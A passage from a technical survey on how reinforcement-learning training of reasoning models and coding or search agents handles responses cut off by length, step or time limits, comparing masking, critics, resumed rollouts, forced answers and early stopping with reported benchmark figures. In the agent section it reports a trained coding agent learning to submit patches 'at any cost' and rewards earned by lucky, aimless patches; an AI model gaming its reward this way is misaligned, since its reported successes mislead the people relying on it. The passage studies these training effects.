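- it is either correct or incomplete, rather than wrong
- its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 tokens before them
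- a random draw selects it, with probability ρ

All other responses keep their usual advantage, so the loops that the third condition detects still count as failures. Masked responses remain in the group baseline.

The third condition takes little compute to check but misses many loops. Because it compares the last 128 tokens with the previous 128, it catches an exact loop only if the loop's length divides 128. A response that repeats the same 50 tokens, for example, passes as free of repetition. The test also misses loops in which one word or number changes each time. A backward search such as Liu and colleagues' is probably more reliable.

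The random draw limits how fast responses get longer. With ρ at 30%, they lengthened about as fast as with full masking. The smaller the proportion masked, the longer accuracy kept improving and the higher it peaked. More masking also made the model's responses to the same problem more alike. Conditional masking was more stable than full masking or no masking, and ended with higher accuracy.

The main experiments trained two Qwen3 models with a limit of 4,000 tokens, eight responses per problem and a reward of 1 for code that passed every test. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench v6 problems solved, averaged over four attempts.

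| Model and test limit | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with two changes from *DAPO* | MicroCoder-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | 16.1 | 19.3 | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 16.1 | 19.3 | 20.4 | 24.0 |
| 4 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | 34.1 | 35.6 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
| 4 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 34.7 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 38.7 |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained at 16,000 tokens showed a similar pattern, with 35.4% for GRPO, 36.9% for GRPO with the two changes and 39.3% for the full method.

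This improvement can't all be attributed to masking, because MicroCoder-GRPO also drops the penalty for drifting from the original model and lets each update raise the probability of rare words further. The third column of scores includes both of those changes, so the fairest comparison is between the last two columns, where the gains range from 1.8 to 3.6 points. Even these gains may come partly from the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. MicroCoder-GRPO chooses the temperature according to how diverse the responses are.

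The scores at 8,000 tokens are more directly relevant to masking. The extra room did not improve the smaller model's score after training with either version of GRPO, but it added 0.7 points after training with MicroCoder-GRPO. This small gain suggests that MicroCoder-GRPO taught the model to make some use of longer responses.

Another way to spare good reasoning is to mask parts of a response. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, split each response into steps at its blank lines and measure the model's confidence in each step by the average log-probability of its tokens. In wrong or unfinished responses, they set the advantage to zero for the 30% of steps with the highest confidence, and the rest keep their penalty. In correct responses, the code masks the 30% with the lowest confidence.

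With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a training limit of 4,000 tokens, this method averaged 54.5% on five mathematics tests, compared with 53.6% for ordinary GRPO, and its responses were about a tenth shorter. The method changes how training treats both correct and failed responses, so this small gain doesn't show how much it helps with unfinished ones. Confidence may also be a poor guide to which steps to protect, because a model caught in a loop usually assigns high probability to the text it is repeating. The rule could then protect the repeated text and penalise the reasoning before it.

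### Can a short early limit do lasting harm?

Many developers start training with a short limit and raise it later, because short responses take less compute to generate. He et al. tested whether this lowers accuracy. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 16,000 tokens throughout, and another with a limit of 8,000 tokens for 540 steps and 16,000 after that. Both reached about 60% on the 2024 AIME. The second copy caught up within roughly 500 steps of the change, and its training took about 100 fewer hours across 1,000 steps.

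*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), on NVIDIA's earlier model, shows the same recovery in more detail. Training with an 8,000-token limit first lowered accuracy, which took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. After the limit rose to 16,000 tokens, the average response grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 55% to 62%.

Starting with a short length limit may even help. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, a model trained at 8,000 tokens and then at 16,000 scored 56.7% on the 2025 AIME, while one that skipped the 8,000-token stage levelled off at 51.8%. NVIDIA's researchers suspect that their model had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write reasoning too long and complex for its size, and that the 8,000-token stage taught it a more compact style.

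*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* reports the opposite. Short length limits early in training made responses shorter and less varied, and these effects persisted after the limit rose. The damage was greater when the first limit was tighter or training under it lasted longer, and beyond a certain point the models hardly recovered.

The number of training steps alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compared runs of 1,200, 1,600 and 2,300 steps at an 8,000-token limit. After the next stage, these runs scored 56.7%, 56.7% and 54.8% on the 2025 AIME, and 65.3%, 66.3% and 66.1% on the 2024 test. The longest run may have slightly lowered the 2025 score, but the model could still learn to use a higher limit.

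The starting models differ more. The models in He and colleagues' and NVIDIA's experiments had already learned long reasoning, so a short limit made them do less of it. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* mainly used Qwen3 models that don't reason at length by default and whose responses normally grow during training. A tight limit stops that growth before the model has learned to use longer responses. When the limit rises, returning to long reasoning is easier than learning it for the first time, which is especially hard if the model's responses have become so similar that it rarely tries anything longer.

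In both of their runs, He and colleagues also used code that kept the model's responses varied by adding a reward for randomness whenever its choice of words became too predictable. If the damage lasts because responses lose variety, this reward may have prevented lasting damage. The teams also trained on different tasks, one on mathematics and the other on programming, but no experiment has varied the task while keeping the model and the rest of the method fixed.

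A limit that is too tight can hurt even a model that already reasons at length. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,000 tokens. More than 45% of its responses were unfinished at first, over 10% still were after 200 steps, and its AIME score fell by 4.1 points. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, ordinary GRPO with a 4,000-token limit kept making responses shorter, but accuracy began to fluctuate and then slowly declined. *Nemotron-Cascade* avoided an early drop in its 14-billion-parameter model, which was already accurate, by starting at 28,000 tokens instead of 24,000. It then raised the limit after 100 to 200 steps at each stage, depending on how soon the share of unfinished responses reached 10%.

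### What to measure first

Before choosing a treatment, a developer should measure the share of responses that are unfinished. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* set its limit at 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of responses would reach it at the start. The developer should keep measuring during training because the share changes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that it fluctuated in many runs and sometimes rose as responses grew longer. With a limit of 34,000 tokens, the share briefly reached about 4% before falling below 2%. It also helps to record the share by difficulty, because an average can hide hard problems on which most responses are unfinished.

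The next number is the share of all responses, not just unfinished ones, that are loops. A higher limit won't help loops finish, and masking them does little to train the model to stop producing them.

The last factor is how many unfinished responses would have been correct with a higher length limit. Wang and colleagues found a way to estimate this with little compute. They generated responses with a limit of 8,000 tokens, cut them to 4,000 and ran the checker again. About 29% of the correct responses now failed, and most of these had lost only the final answer or the last few steps. The same responses can be cut at other lengths to show the effect of any shorter limit.

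That 29% is a share of the correct responses, but the choice of treatment depends on the share of unfinished responses that would have been correct with more tokens. Suppose 100 of 200 responses are correct with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and 70 of the 200 are longer than 4,000. If a 4,000-token limit cuts off 29 of the correct responses, then 29 of the 70 unfinished responses, or 41%, would have been correct with more tokens. The other 71 correct responses finish within the limit, so the average reward at 4,000 tokens is 71/200, or about 0.36, which is also the value that masking implies for each unfinished response. If users will have 8,000 tokens, masking is much closer to the truth than a zero reward. If the limit had cut off only 5 correct responses, the share would be 7%, and a zero reward would be closer. Some of the 70 may also be unfinished at 8,000 tokens, so these percentages are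 lower bounds for users who allow longer responses.

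## Can the missing outcome be estimated or obtained?

Knowing what share of unfinished responses would have been correct doesn't identify which ones. Treating each response individually requires either an estimate of how that response would have ended or an actual ending. A critic can supply the estimate. To get an ending, the code can let the model continue the response later or make it answer immediately.

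### Estimating the outcome with a critic

ByteDance's *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization*, or T-PPO, adapts PPO to learn from unfinished responses. In each training step, the model adds up to 8,000 tokens to every response, up to a total of 24,000. When a response ends, a new problem takes its place. Unfinished responses continue in the next step, but training uses their latest tokens immediately, before anyone knows whether the answer will be right.

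The method relies on generalised advantage estimation, which is PPO's weighted sum of δ, the change in the critic's prediction plus any reward at each token. The advantage of token t is

A(t) = δ(t) + λδ(t+1) + λ²δ(t+2) + …

where λ, here 0.95, determines how fast the influence of later tokens fades. The sum normally runs to the end of the response. In an unfinished response it has to stop at the cut, and T-PPO assumes that the critic's prediction just after the last token is the same as just before it. No reward arrives there either, so the last δ is zero. This is a mild assumption, because a single token rarely changes a response's prospects.

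Suppose the critic's predictions before the last four tokens are 0.40, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.60. The table compares T-PPO's advantages with those the code would compute if it treated the cut as a failure with a reward of zero.

| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage in T-PPO | Advantage if the cut is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth from last | 0.40 | +0.19 | −0.32 |
| Third from last | 0.40 | +0.20 | −0.34 |
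| Second from last | 0.60 | 0 | −0.57 |
| Last | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |

Treating the cut as a failure discourages all four tokens, even the one that raised the prediction from 0.40 to 0.60. But the effect fades with distance from the cut. Its weight falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, ten tokens earlier and to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, 100 tokens earlier. In a window of 8,000 tokens, how the cut is treated directly affects little more than the last hundred. T-PPO can also leave the most recent tokens out of the update, since their advantages are the least reliable.

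The influence of a real outcome fades just as fast. A correct answer directly raises the advantages of the tokens shortly before it, but the advantage of a token thousands of places earlier depends almost entirely on how the critic's prediction changed over the next few dozen tokens. The outcome can therefore affect the training of early tokens only through the critic, so the critic's predictions have to be accurate. T-PPO trains the critic only on finished responses and uses the actual final reward as the target for every token, so the critic is never trained on its own predictions.

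ByteDance's researchers tested T-PPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It scored 62% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 60% for VAPO, an earlier PPO-based method, and 52% for a version of PPO that generates and trains asynchronously. The lead over VAPO is only about half a problem out of 30. The reduction in training time is more impressive, at about 60% compared with PPO for responses of up to 20,000 tokens. The asynchronous version took about as long per step as T-PPO but needed 11,200 steps instead of 6,720.

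### A pause is not a final stop

T-PPO uses its estimate when a response reaches the end of the 8,000-token window, where the model only pauses. Because the response will continue, Pardo and colleagues' argument for bootstrapping applies whether or not the final limit is part of the task.

T-PPO stops a response permanently at 24,000 tokens. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* doesn't describe a separate treatment for responses that reach this limit, but its reward rule gives 1 to a response that contains the correct final answer and 0 to any other. A response that reaches the limit without an answer should therefore get 0. If so, T-PPO bootstraps when it pauses a response but gives 0 at the final limit, so its results don't show that an estimate works better than 0 at that limit.

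The critic's estimates for long text depend on whether the code counts responses stopped at 24,000 tokens as finished when it trains the critic. If it does, the critic learns that very long text often earns nothing. If the code counts only responses with an end token, the critic will probably overestimate the reward for long text, because its training sample leaves out the responses that were cut off.

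### When the critic is wrong

A critic that overestimates by the same amount everywhere does little harm at a pause, because advantages there depend only on changes in its prediction. (A constant error does matter if an estimate replaces the reward in a group of responses, since the push to finish is then a − v.) A prediction that rises for no good reason is more dangerous. If it rises a little whenever the model writes that it will check its work, a passage of empty checking gets positive advantages, and there is no outcome to correct the critic until the response ends.

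The critic can learn from the eventual failure, but the model doesn't get a second update on the passage, because T-PPO trains it on each token only once. The next critic may be better, but by then the model may have learned to ramble. The T-PPO experiments did not test for this. Response length rose, fell, rose again and settled above that of ordinary PPO. ByteDance's researchers take the extra length as a sign that the model kept its ability to reason at length. The model's high score supports this interpretation, but a critic that favoured rambling would also lengthen responses.

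Once the critic has detected a loop, its prediction stays low and flat, so the repeated tokens get advantages close to zero. Only the tokens around the start of the loop, where the prediction falls, get a clear penalty.

Critics can also be too pessimistic. In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, Wang, Bowden and colleagues note that a robot's recorded attempts at a task often end in a time-out, which looks the same in the data as a failure. A critic trained on such data underestimates the robot. Their method first calculates values for situations that came before an observed success. It then gives a timed-out attempt credit if the attempt passed through a similar situation, and treats it as a failure only if it never did. This bases the estimate on observed successes, but it requires attempts that resemble one another, which may be harder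 to find among long chains of reasoning.

GRPO has no critic to estimate the missing outcome, and using the group's average reward instead would give every unfinished response in the group the same value. Developers who use group baselines therefore have more reason than those with a critic to obtain the actual outcome.

### Resuming the response later

The simplest way to learn how a response ends is to let the model finish it. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report from Moonshot AI, calls this "partial rollouts". Each training step has a fixed token budget per response. If a response needs more, the system saves the unfinished text and continues it in the next step, so one long response doesn't delay the others. Only the newest segment has to come from the current model, and the code can leave older segments out of the update.

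Saving an unfinished response to continue later postpones the final limit but doesn't remove it. A diagram of the Kimi system distinguishes responses "cut by length" from those saved for later. The system also detects responses that repeat text and ends them early, so that a loop doesn't continue for several more steps. It can give these responses an extra penalty.

Later systems pause unfinished responses when a batch is full. *APRIL* (2025) starts more responses than it needs, stops generating when enough have finished, and resumes the rest later. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, does much the same and trains only on completed responses. This suits group baselines because every response in the update has a real reward. But the first batches contain mostly short responses, and the long ones arrive later, partly written by older versions of the model.

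Those older segments can harm training. *RollVerify* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training, which waits for every response, with partial rollouts and its own repaired version of them. The table shows percentage scores and computing time in GPU days, where one GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day.

| Model | Treatment | AIME 2024 | Average of four mathematics tests | GPU days |
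|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Wait for every response | 40.3 | 57.3 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Pause and resume | 23.7 | 45.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Pause, repair and resume | 39.8 | 57.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Wait for every response | 52.3 | 62.5 | 112 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Pause and resume | 36.8 | 53.1 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Pause, repair and resume | 52.0 | 62.5 | 65.1 |

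Plain partial rollouts nearly halved the compute but lowered the AIME score by about 16 points in both models. The repair recovered almost all of the lost points and kept most of the reduction in compute.

To repair a paused response, the code recalculates the probability of each token under the updated model. If a token had a probability of 0.50 when the model wrote it and has 0.40 now, the ratio is 0.8, and the shift is its distance from 1, or 0.2. The code cuts the response at the first segment whose average shift is too large, and then at the first single token whose shift is too large. The current model continues from what is left. If too little text remains after these checks, training goes back to waiting for every response to finish.

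The age of the text was a poor substitute for this measurement. In a smaller model, partial rollouts lowered the AIME score from 29.4% to 19.5%, and discarding responses older than a set number of steps raised it to 21.2% at best. Discarding responses with a large average shift instead raised it to 29.9%, but training then used more resources than if it had waited for every response.

Mixed authorship doesn't always do this much damage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes training in which the generating machines receive new weights in the middle of a response and continue generating. This reached about the same final accuracy as the common practice of making several updates on each large batch, with less compute. Training worked equally well whether the text could be up to four or up to eight updates old.

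That comparison used two methods that both trained on outdated text, so the loss relative to fresh text could have been larger than it suggests. The starting models may also matter, because Yao and colleagues began with models trained only to predict text, which probably change faster during reinforcement learning than the fine-tuned model in the other experiment. The training formulas also differed in how they corrected for outdated text.

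T-PPO avoids much of this problem because it trains on each segment in the step that produced it, so the tokens are fresh, although the text before them may be old. To do this, it relies on the critic's estimate instead of waiting for the real outcome, by which time the segment would be old too.

### Making the model answer

The code can interrupt the reasoning and ask for an answer instead of waiting for the model to finish. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* includes this in its recommended recipe, ScaleRL, and cites GLM-4.1V and Qwen3 as earlier models trained this way. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the code inserts a sentence that begins "Okay, time is up", followed by the marker that ends the reasoning. The model then has about 2,000 tokens for its solution, which the checker scores as usual. The random timing is meant to help the model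 cope with different reasoning lengths. This method resembles training with varied token budgets, except that the model doesn't know its budget in advance.

Interrupting the model and making it answer takes far less compute than resuming the response, because the model writes only a short solution. But this measures what the model can answer from the reasoning it has so far, rather than what it would have answered with more room. That is the right measure if users will also interrupt the model. If they will let it finish, scoring the forced answer gives too little credit to reasoning that was one step from a solution.

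Forced answers are not clearly better than a length penalty. In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, an 8-billion-parameter model reached about the same final accuracy with a length penalty like *DAPO*'s, applied only to correct responses, as with interruptions that forced an answer. The final pass rates of all variants in that comparison were within the 0.02 margin of error.

Some responses also remain unfinished after the interruption. In the ScaleRL runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, their share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. With a larger model it stayed below 2%, perhaps because that model followed the interruption more reliably. In earlier runs without the full recipe, 10% to 15% of responses were sometimes cut off, and training then typically became unstable and did not recover without intervention.

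*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) suggests why answers can overrun too. When models were interrupted early on hard mathematics and programming problems, they often continued to reason inside the answer, which was sometimes ten times as long as an answer given after complete reasoning. In training, such an answer could easily use up the 2,000 tokens. In use, a count of only the tokens before the interruption would miss this extra reasoning.

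Forced answers also reduce the incentive to stop voluntarily. Suppose the model finishes on its own with probability q, and its answers are correct with probability a when it finishes and f when they are forced. The expected reward is then qa + (1 − q)f, so finishing raises it by a − f. If forced answers are as accurate as voluntary ones, the model gains nothing by stopping on its own. The code should leave the sentence inserted to force an answer out of the update, because the model did not generate it.

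The more troubling weakness is that a forced answer can be right by luck. Take the earlier group with three correct responses, two wrong ones and three unfinished ones. If the code forces answers from the unfinished ones and one guess is right, four of the eight responses score 1, and the lucky one gets an advantage of +1. GRPO gives that advantage to all of its tokens, including thousands that may not have helped reach the answer. If the unfinished responses had received zero reward instead, those tokens would have got −0.77. The ScaleRL comparison measured how often answers were right, so it can't separate reasoned answers from lucky ones.

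An untested safeguard against lucky guesses would be to force several answers from the same point and average their rewards. If one of eight answers were correct, the response would get 0.125, instead of the 1 it could get from a single lucky answer. The extra answers would be short compared with 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and they would give group-based methods an estimate for each response without a critic. Random guessing would still earn a quarter of the reward on average on questions with four options.

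### Stopping unpromising responses on purpose

If a critic can estimate how a response will end, the code can also use the estimate to stop it early. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, do this with a rule that combines the critic's prediction with a sign of uncertainty from the model. At each token, they compare the word the model drew with its most likely word:

regret = log(probability of the most likely word) − log(probability of the word drawn).

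If the favourite had a probability of 60% and the model drew a word with 20%, the regret is log 3, or about 1.1. The code rescales this number by its recent average and spread, and smooths it so that each new token contributes a tenth. It stops the response when

smoothed regret > β × max(V, 0.2),

where V is the critic's prediction. A response that the critic rates at 0.8 can therefore accumulate four times as much regret as one rated at 0.2. The code adjusts β so that it stops about a quarter of responses. The rule stays off at the start of training, until the critic's predictions have settled.

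Li and colleagues give a stopped response a reward of −1 without estimating what might have followed. The penalty falls mainly on the tokens just before the stop, which they expect to be close to the mistake.

A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model trained with a limit of 8,192 tokens scored 46.3% on the 2024 AIME and 87.4% on MATH-500 with ESPO, compared with 45.3% and 85.4% with PPO. ESPO also generated 22% fewer tokens during training. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it generated 13% fewer and raised the average score over three tests from 57.0% to 59.1%.

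When the code stopped the same share of responses at random, the AIME score fell to 42.4%, so it matters which responses are stopped. Changing the rule also produced scores below plain PPO: 43.7% without the failure penalty, 44.2% without the initial delay, 44.0% with the critic's prediction alone, and 44.8% with regret alone. A developer who gets one part wrong could therefore save little or nothing and end up with a worse model.

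Li and colleagues counted mistaken stops by letting responses continue past the point where the rule would have stopped them and checking which ones turned out to be correct. Mistaken stops averaged 2.7%, which they describe both as a share of all responses and as a share of the correct ones. If it is a share of all responses, and the rule stops a quarter of them, about one in nine stopped responses would have been correct.

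In the experiments with the smaller model, its choice of words stayed more varied under the rule than with PPO, even though the rule might be expected to reduce exploration by making the model avoid unlikely words. Li and colleagues think the choice of words was less varied with PPO because PPO also penalises the tokens after a mistake, many of which are not themselves mistakes.

The rule misses responses that are confidently wrong, since their regret is close to zero. It probably misses most loops too, since models tend to repeat themselves with high confidence. Adding Kimi's search for repeated text would catch these loops, which are the safest responses to stop.

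The scheduler in *TAILROLL* also stops responses early, but the training code masks those responses instead of giving them a failure reward. This makes sense because the scheduler stops responses that are delaying a step, whereas ESPO stops those that look likely to fail. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* warns that early stopping is riskier when success depends on a late action, as it often does for agents. In mathematics, an early mistake often ruins the rest of a response, but an agent that makes an early mistake may still recover near the end of its run.

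## What changes when the unfinished response is an agent's run of many steps?

An agent's run alternates between text the model writes and results its tools return. A coding agent may search files, edit one, run the tests, read the errors, and repeat this for dozens of steps. When a limit ends the run, the edited files remain and may already contain a working fix. The training code then has to base the reward on either the state of the files or whether the agent has decided that the work is done.

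### What can stop a run

The context limit covers everything the model reads, so tool results count towards it as well as the agent's own writing. A command that prints a long log can use up the room for many later steps. A step limit counts actions, however short they are. Whether a run hits a time limit also depends on how busy the machines are, so the same run might finish one day and time out on another. A run can also end because the environment fails, for example when a container crashes, and the agent may not have caused the failure.

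It helps to log the different causes of unfinished runs separately. *FC-SWE* (2026), which trains software agents, logs a share of truncated runs that includes those that reached the token budget but not those that reached the limit of 100 interactions. That share could be low even if many runs reached the interaction limit.

If a technical fault stops a run and the code records that run as a failure, the model learns from a mistake it didn't make. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can train other agents. One agent, MiniMax M3, set up its software incorrectly, and automatic health checks cancelled 224 of its 455 trials. It later trained a model on 72 runs, including 26 cancelled trials labelled with zero reward. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), which trains a 9-billion-parameter coding agent, is more careful. If a run's reward is unknown, it leaves the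 whole group of attempts at that task out of the update.

A time limit can produce a misleading reward of zero even after an agent has finished. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which describes training a 32-billion-parameter coding agent, allowed five minutes for testing each patch, or set of code changes. The official evaluation allows 30 minutes, so a correct patch with slow tests could fail in training but pass in the evaluation.

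### A working patch without a submission

Coding agents usually end a run with a special command. In *Training the Whole Agent*, the agent writes its patch to a file with one tool and submits it with a separate command. An agent can therefore fix the bug, check the fix, prepare the patch and still reach the step limit with nothing submitted. A second model reviewed the training runs and advised the agent, among other things, to submit soon after the tests pass instead of exploring until it reaches the step limit.

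Suppose eight agents attempt a task. Three submit a correct patch, two submit a wrong one, and three reach a limit. One of those three has left a working patch behind. The standard GRPO formula then gives these advantages:

| Rule | Submitted, correct | Submitted, wrong | Stopped, working patch | Stopped, no working patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test whatever patch is there | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
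| Give zero without a submission | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Mask stopped runs, counted as zero in the baseline | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |

Together AI objects to the first rule. An agent may stumble on a correct patch within ten steps, not notice, and go on to change unrelated files. If the tests still pass, GRPO reinforces all its steps, including the aimless ones. Together AI argues that such habits accumulate until training collapses, and that an agent should earn a reward only if it deliberately submits its work. The agent would then have a reason to test that work first.

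The opposite rule can work too. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, some of which take more than 300 tool calls. When the agent finishes or reaches a limit, a program runs checks on the result, and the reward depends on how many pass. A run that reaches a limit can therefore earn credit even though the agent never decided to stop. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of such tasks, rose from 49.4% to 64.0% during reinforcement learning.

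This did not cause the collapse that Together AI describes, perhaps partly because Yang and colleagues used a critic, which GRPO lacks. Once all the checks pass, an accurate critic's prediction stays flat, so further aimless steps get an advantage close to zero.

How to grade an unfinished run also depends on what the user receives. Someone who takes over the machine benefits from whatever the agent completed, so it makes sense to grade the machine's final state. But a maintainer who sees only submitted patches gets nothing from a fix the agent never sent.

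### Masking stopped runs or learning from them

Together AI masks every run that reaches the context limit, the step limit or a 20-minute timeout. This extends *DAPO*'s filter, which covers only length. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the extended filter prevented or at least delayed a collapse in reward. In 200 training steps, the final 32-billion-parameter agent improved from 23% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub.

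Together AI also credits masking with making the agent write much less per step. During training, the agent's total text became shorter while its number of steps rose. It still used about 2,000 tokens to work out the cause of a bug, but only 100 to 200 for simple actions such as searching a file. These trends come from a training run that used masking, so they can't show that masking caused them. Any successful attempt has to fit within the limits, and this alone could favour agents that write less on routine steps.

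Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, warn against this kind of filter. In their experiments, overlong runs often came from agents caught in a loop. Leaving these runs out removed examples that could have taught the agent to avoid looping. They write that loops can then become more frequent, but give no figures.

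Their own rule keeps these runs and adds a penalty for steps. A run earns 1 if its patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise. If the number of steps n reaches a threshold L, the code also adds

(L − n) / (T − L),

where T is the step limit. Suppose L is 80 and T is 100. An agent that solves the task in 90 steps earns 0.5, and one that needs all 100 earns 0, the same as an agent that submits a wrong patch after ten steps. A failed run of 100 steps earns −1.

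The step penalty here can cancel the whole reward for success. This makes it harsher than *DAPO*'s graded penalty, under which a correct answer at the length limit still scores higher than a short wrong one.

The step penalty also encourages quick wrong patches on tasks that no attempt solves, as does any penalty that ranks an unfinished response below a wrong answer. Golubev and colleagues observed that their agent learned to submit a patch "at any cost", even when a solution was unlikely. They attribute this to the pass-or-fail reward, but the step penalty probably contributes.

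The agent still improved a lot. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. SWE-rebench is a similar test with newer problems.

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model | 11.4 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| After imitating its own successful runs | 20.5 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| After reinforcement learning with 65,000 tokens | 35.7 | 36.5 | 31.2 |
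| After more training with 131,000 tokens and twice the steps | 39.0 | 35.0 | 31.7 |

During the last stage, runs became longer and more of them ended with a submission. The step penalty evidently did not stop the agent from using more steps when they were available. It is less clear how much the stage itself helped. The score on one test rose by 3.3 points, but scores on the newer problems hardly changed, and the final model was also tested with twice as much context as the one before it.

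### Can both be right?

Together AI wants to remove undeserved successes, while Golubev and colleagues want to keep real failures. Both aims could be met by giving every run without a submission zero reward and keeping it in the update. A lucky patch would then earn nothing, and a loop would still count against the agent. Together AI's comparison does not test this rule, since it only covers training with and without masking.

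Scoring every stopped run as zero would also penalise agents that were making good progress or waiting for a slow machine. As in mathematics, the better rule therefore depends on whether most stopped runs were stuck in loops or were doing sensible work that needed more steps or time.

A comparison in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching the web, with at most eight turns of tool use. About 10% to 15% of runs reached a limit without an answer. These runs received a reward of −0.2, which counted in the group baseline, but the code masked them from the update. When the researchers instead trained on them as negative examples, scores fell on every measure.

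| Treatment of stopped runs | Multi-step questions | GPQA | WebWalkerQA | GAIA, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.650 | 0.475 | 0.474 | 0.510 |
| Train on them as failures | 0.631 | 0.457 | 0.432 | 0.497 |

An agent can't loop for long in eight turns, so many of these runs probably needed more turns. The agents also usually erred by answering after too few searches, the opposite of looping. Zeng and colleagues found that agents that searched more were more accurate, and that cutting the limit from eight turns to six lowered all four scores. A strong push to finish would make the agents' habit of answering too early worse. By the formulas given earlier, masking keeps only a fraction 1 − q of that push, which is 10% to 15% here.

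Combining the −0.2 reward for stopped runs with masking can make wrong answers more likely. Suppose 14 of 16 runs give a wrong answer worth 0 and two reach the limit. Each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.38. The two stopped runs would balance this with −2.65 each, but the code masks them, so the whole update reinforces wrong answers. If stopped runs earned 0 instead, this group would produce no update.

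### Penalising the behaviour instead of the cutoff

For some tasks, a plain penalty for not answering is reasonable. Zheng, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to search old conversations for the answer to a question. The agent had 20 turns. A submitted answer earned between 0 and 1, and a run that ended without one earned −1. The penalty was meant to teach the agent to stop searching once it had found enough. Training raised accuracy on new conversations from 48.6% to 66.8%, although this result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

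The conversation used for training had only about 17,600 tokens, so 20 turns of searching should usually be enough. The same reward of −1 for giving no answer would be harder to justify for an agent that may need a hundred turns. It also makes any answer score better than none, even a guess with no evidence behind it.

A more selective approach is to penalise particular bad behaviours. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions about images and text. An unsuccessful run loses 0.1 from its reward if the agent gives up after fewer than three tool calls, 0.1 if it gets stuck repeating phrases, and 0.1 if it uses up the text allowance for a turn without calling a tool or giving a correct answer. The penalty for repeated searches is also 0.1, and it applies even when the final answer is correct. There is no separate penalty for reaching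 the turn limit.

Unlike a penalty for the cutoff, this rule can separate an agent that loops from one that is still making progress. But Tai and colleagues also set the lowest possible reward to zero, so an agent that earns no credit for its answer gets zero whether it loops, gives up early or searches sensibly. The penalties can therefore change the reward only if the answer was at least partly correct, and they don't provide the negative examples that Golubev and colleagues want for completely failed runs.

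*LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) instead lets a stalled search start again. Its 9-billion-parameter agent uses a search engine sensitive to exact wording, so a good query may find nothing if it uses the wrong keywords. If the agent's text reaches a set length without an answer, the code deletes everything except the instructions and the question. The agent then tries again, up to a maximum number of resets.

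The reset gives the run another chance to finish with a real outcome. If 60% of attempts finish before the set length, and attempts are independent, one reset raises the share of runs that finish to 84%. The deleted attempt still takes computing time, but it doesn't enter the update, so, as with discarding, training doesn't make such stalled searches less likely. Resetting therefore works better when a run stalls because of unlucky search terms than when the model habitually repeats the same search.

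### When use allows more steps than training

Developers often set much lower limits for agents in training than in use, because each update needs several long runs for every task. *Training the Whole Agent* allows 64,000 tokens and 60 turns in training but 128,000 tokens and 150 turns in testing. With ordinary GRPO, the average training run took 52 of its 60 turns, so a large share of runs probably reached the turn limit or came close to it. The same runs averaged about 32,000 tokens, half the context limit. For this agent, raising the turn limit would probably let more runs finish than raising the context limit.

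The training limit in *Training the Whole Agent* is only a convenience, and the paper treats runs stopped by it as unusable for updates. But this leaves only runs in which the agent submitted within the limit, which could favour agents that skip checks. The average number of tests per run did fall from 2.87 early in the first pass through the tasks to 1.58 early in the second, though the experiment does not establish why.

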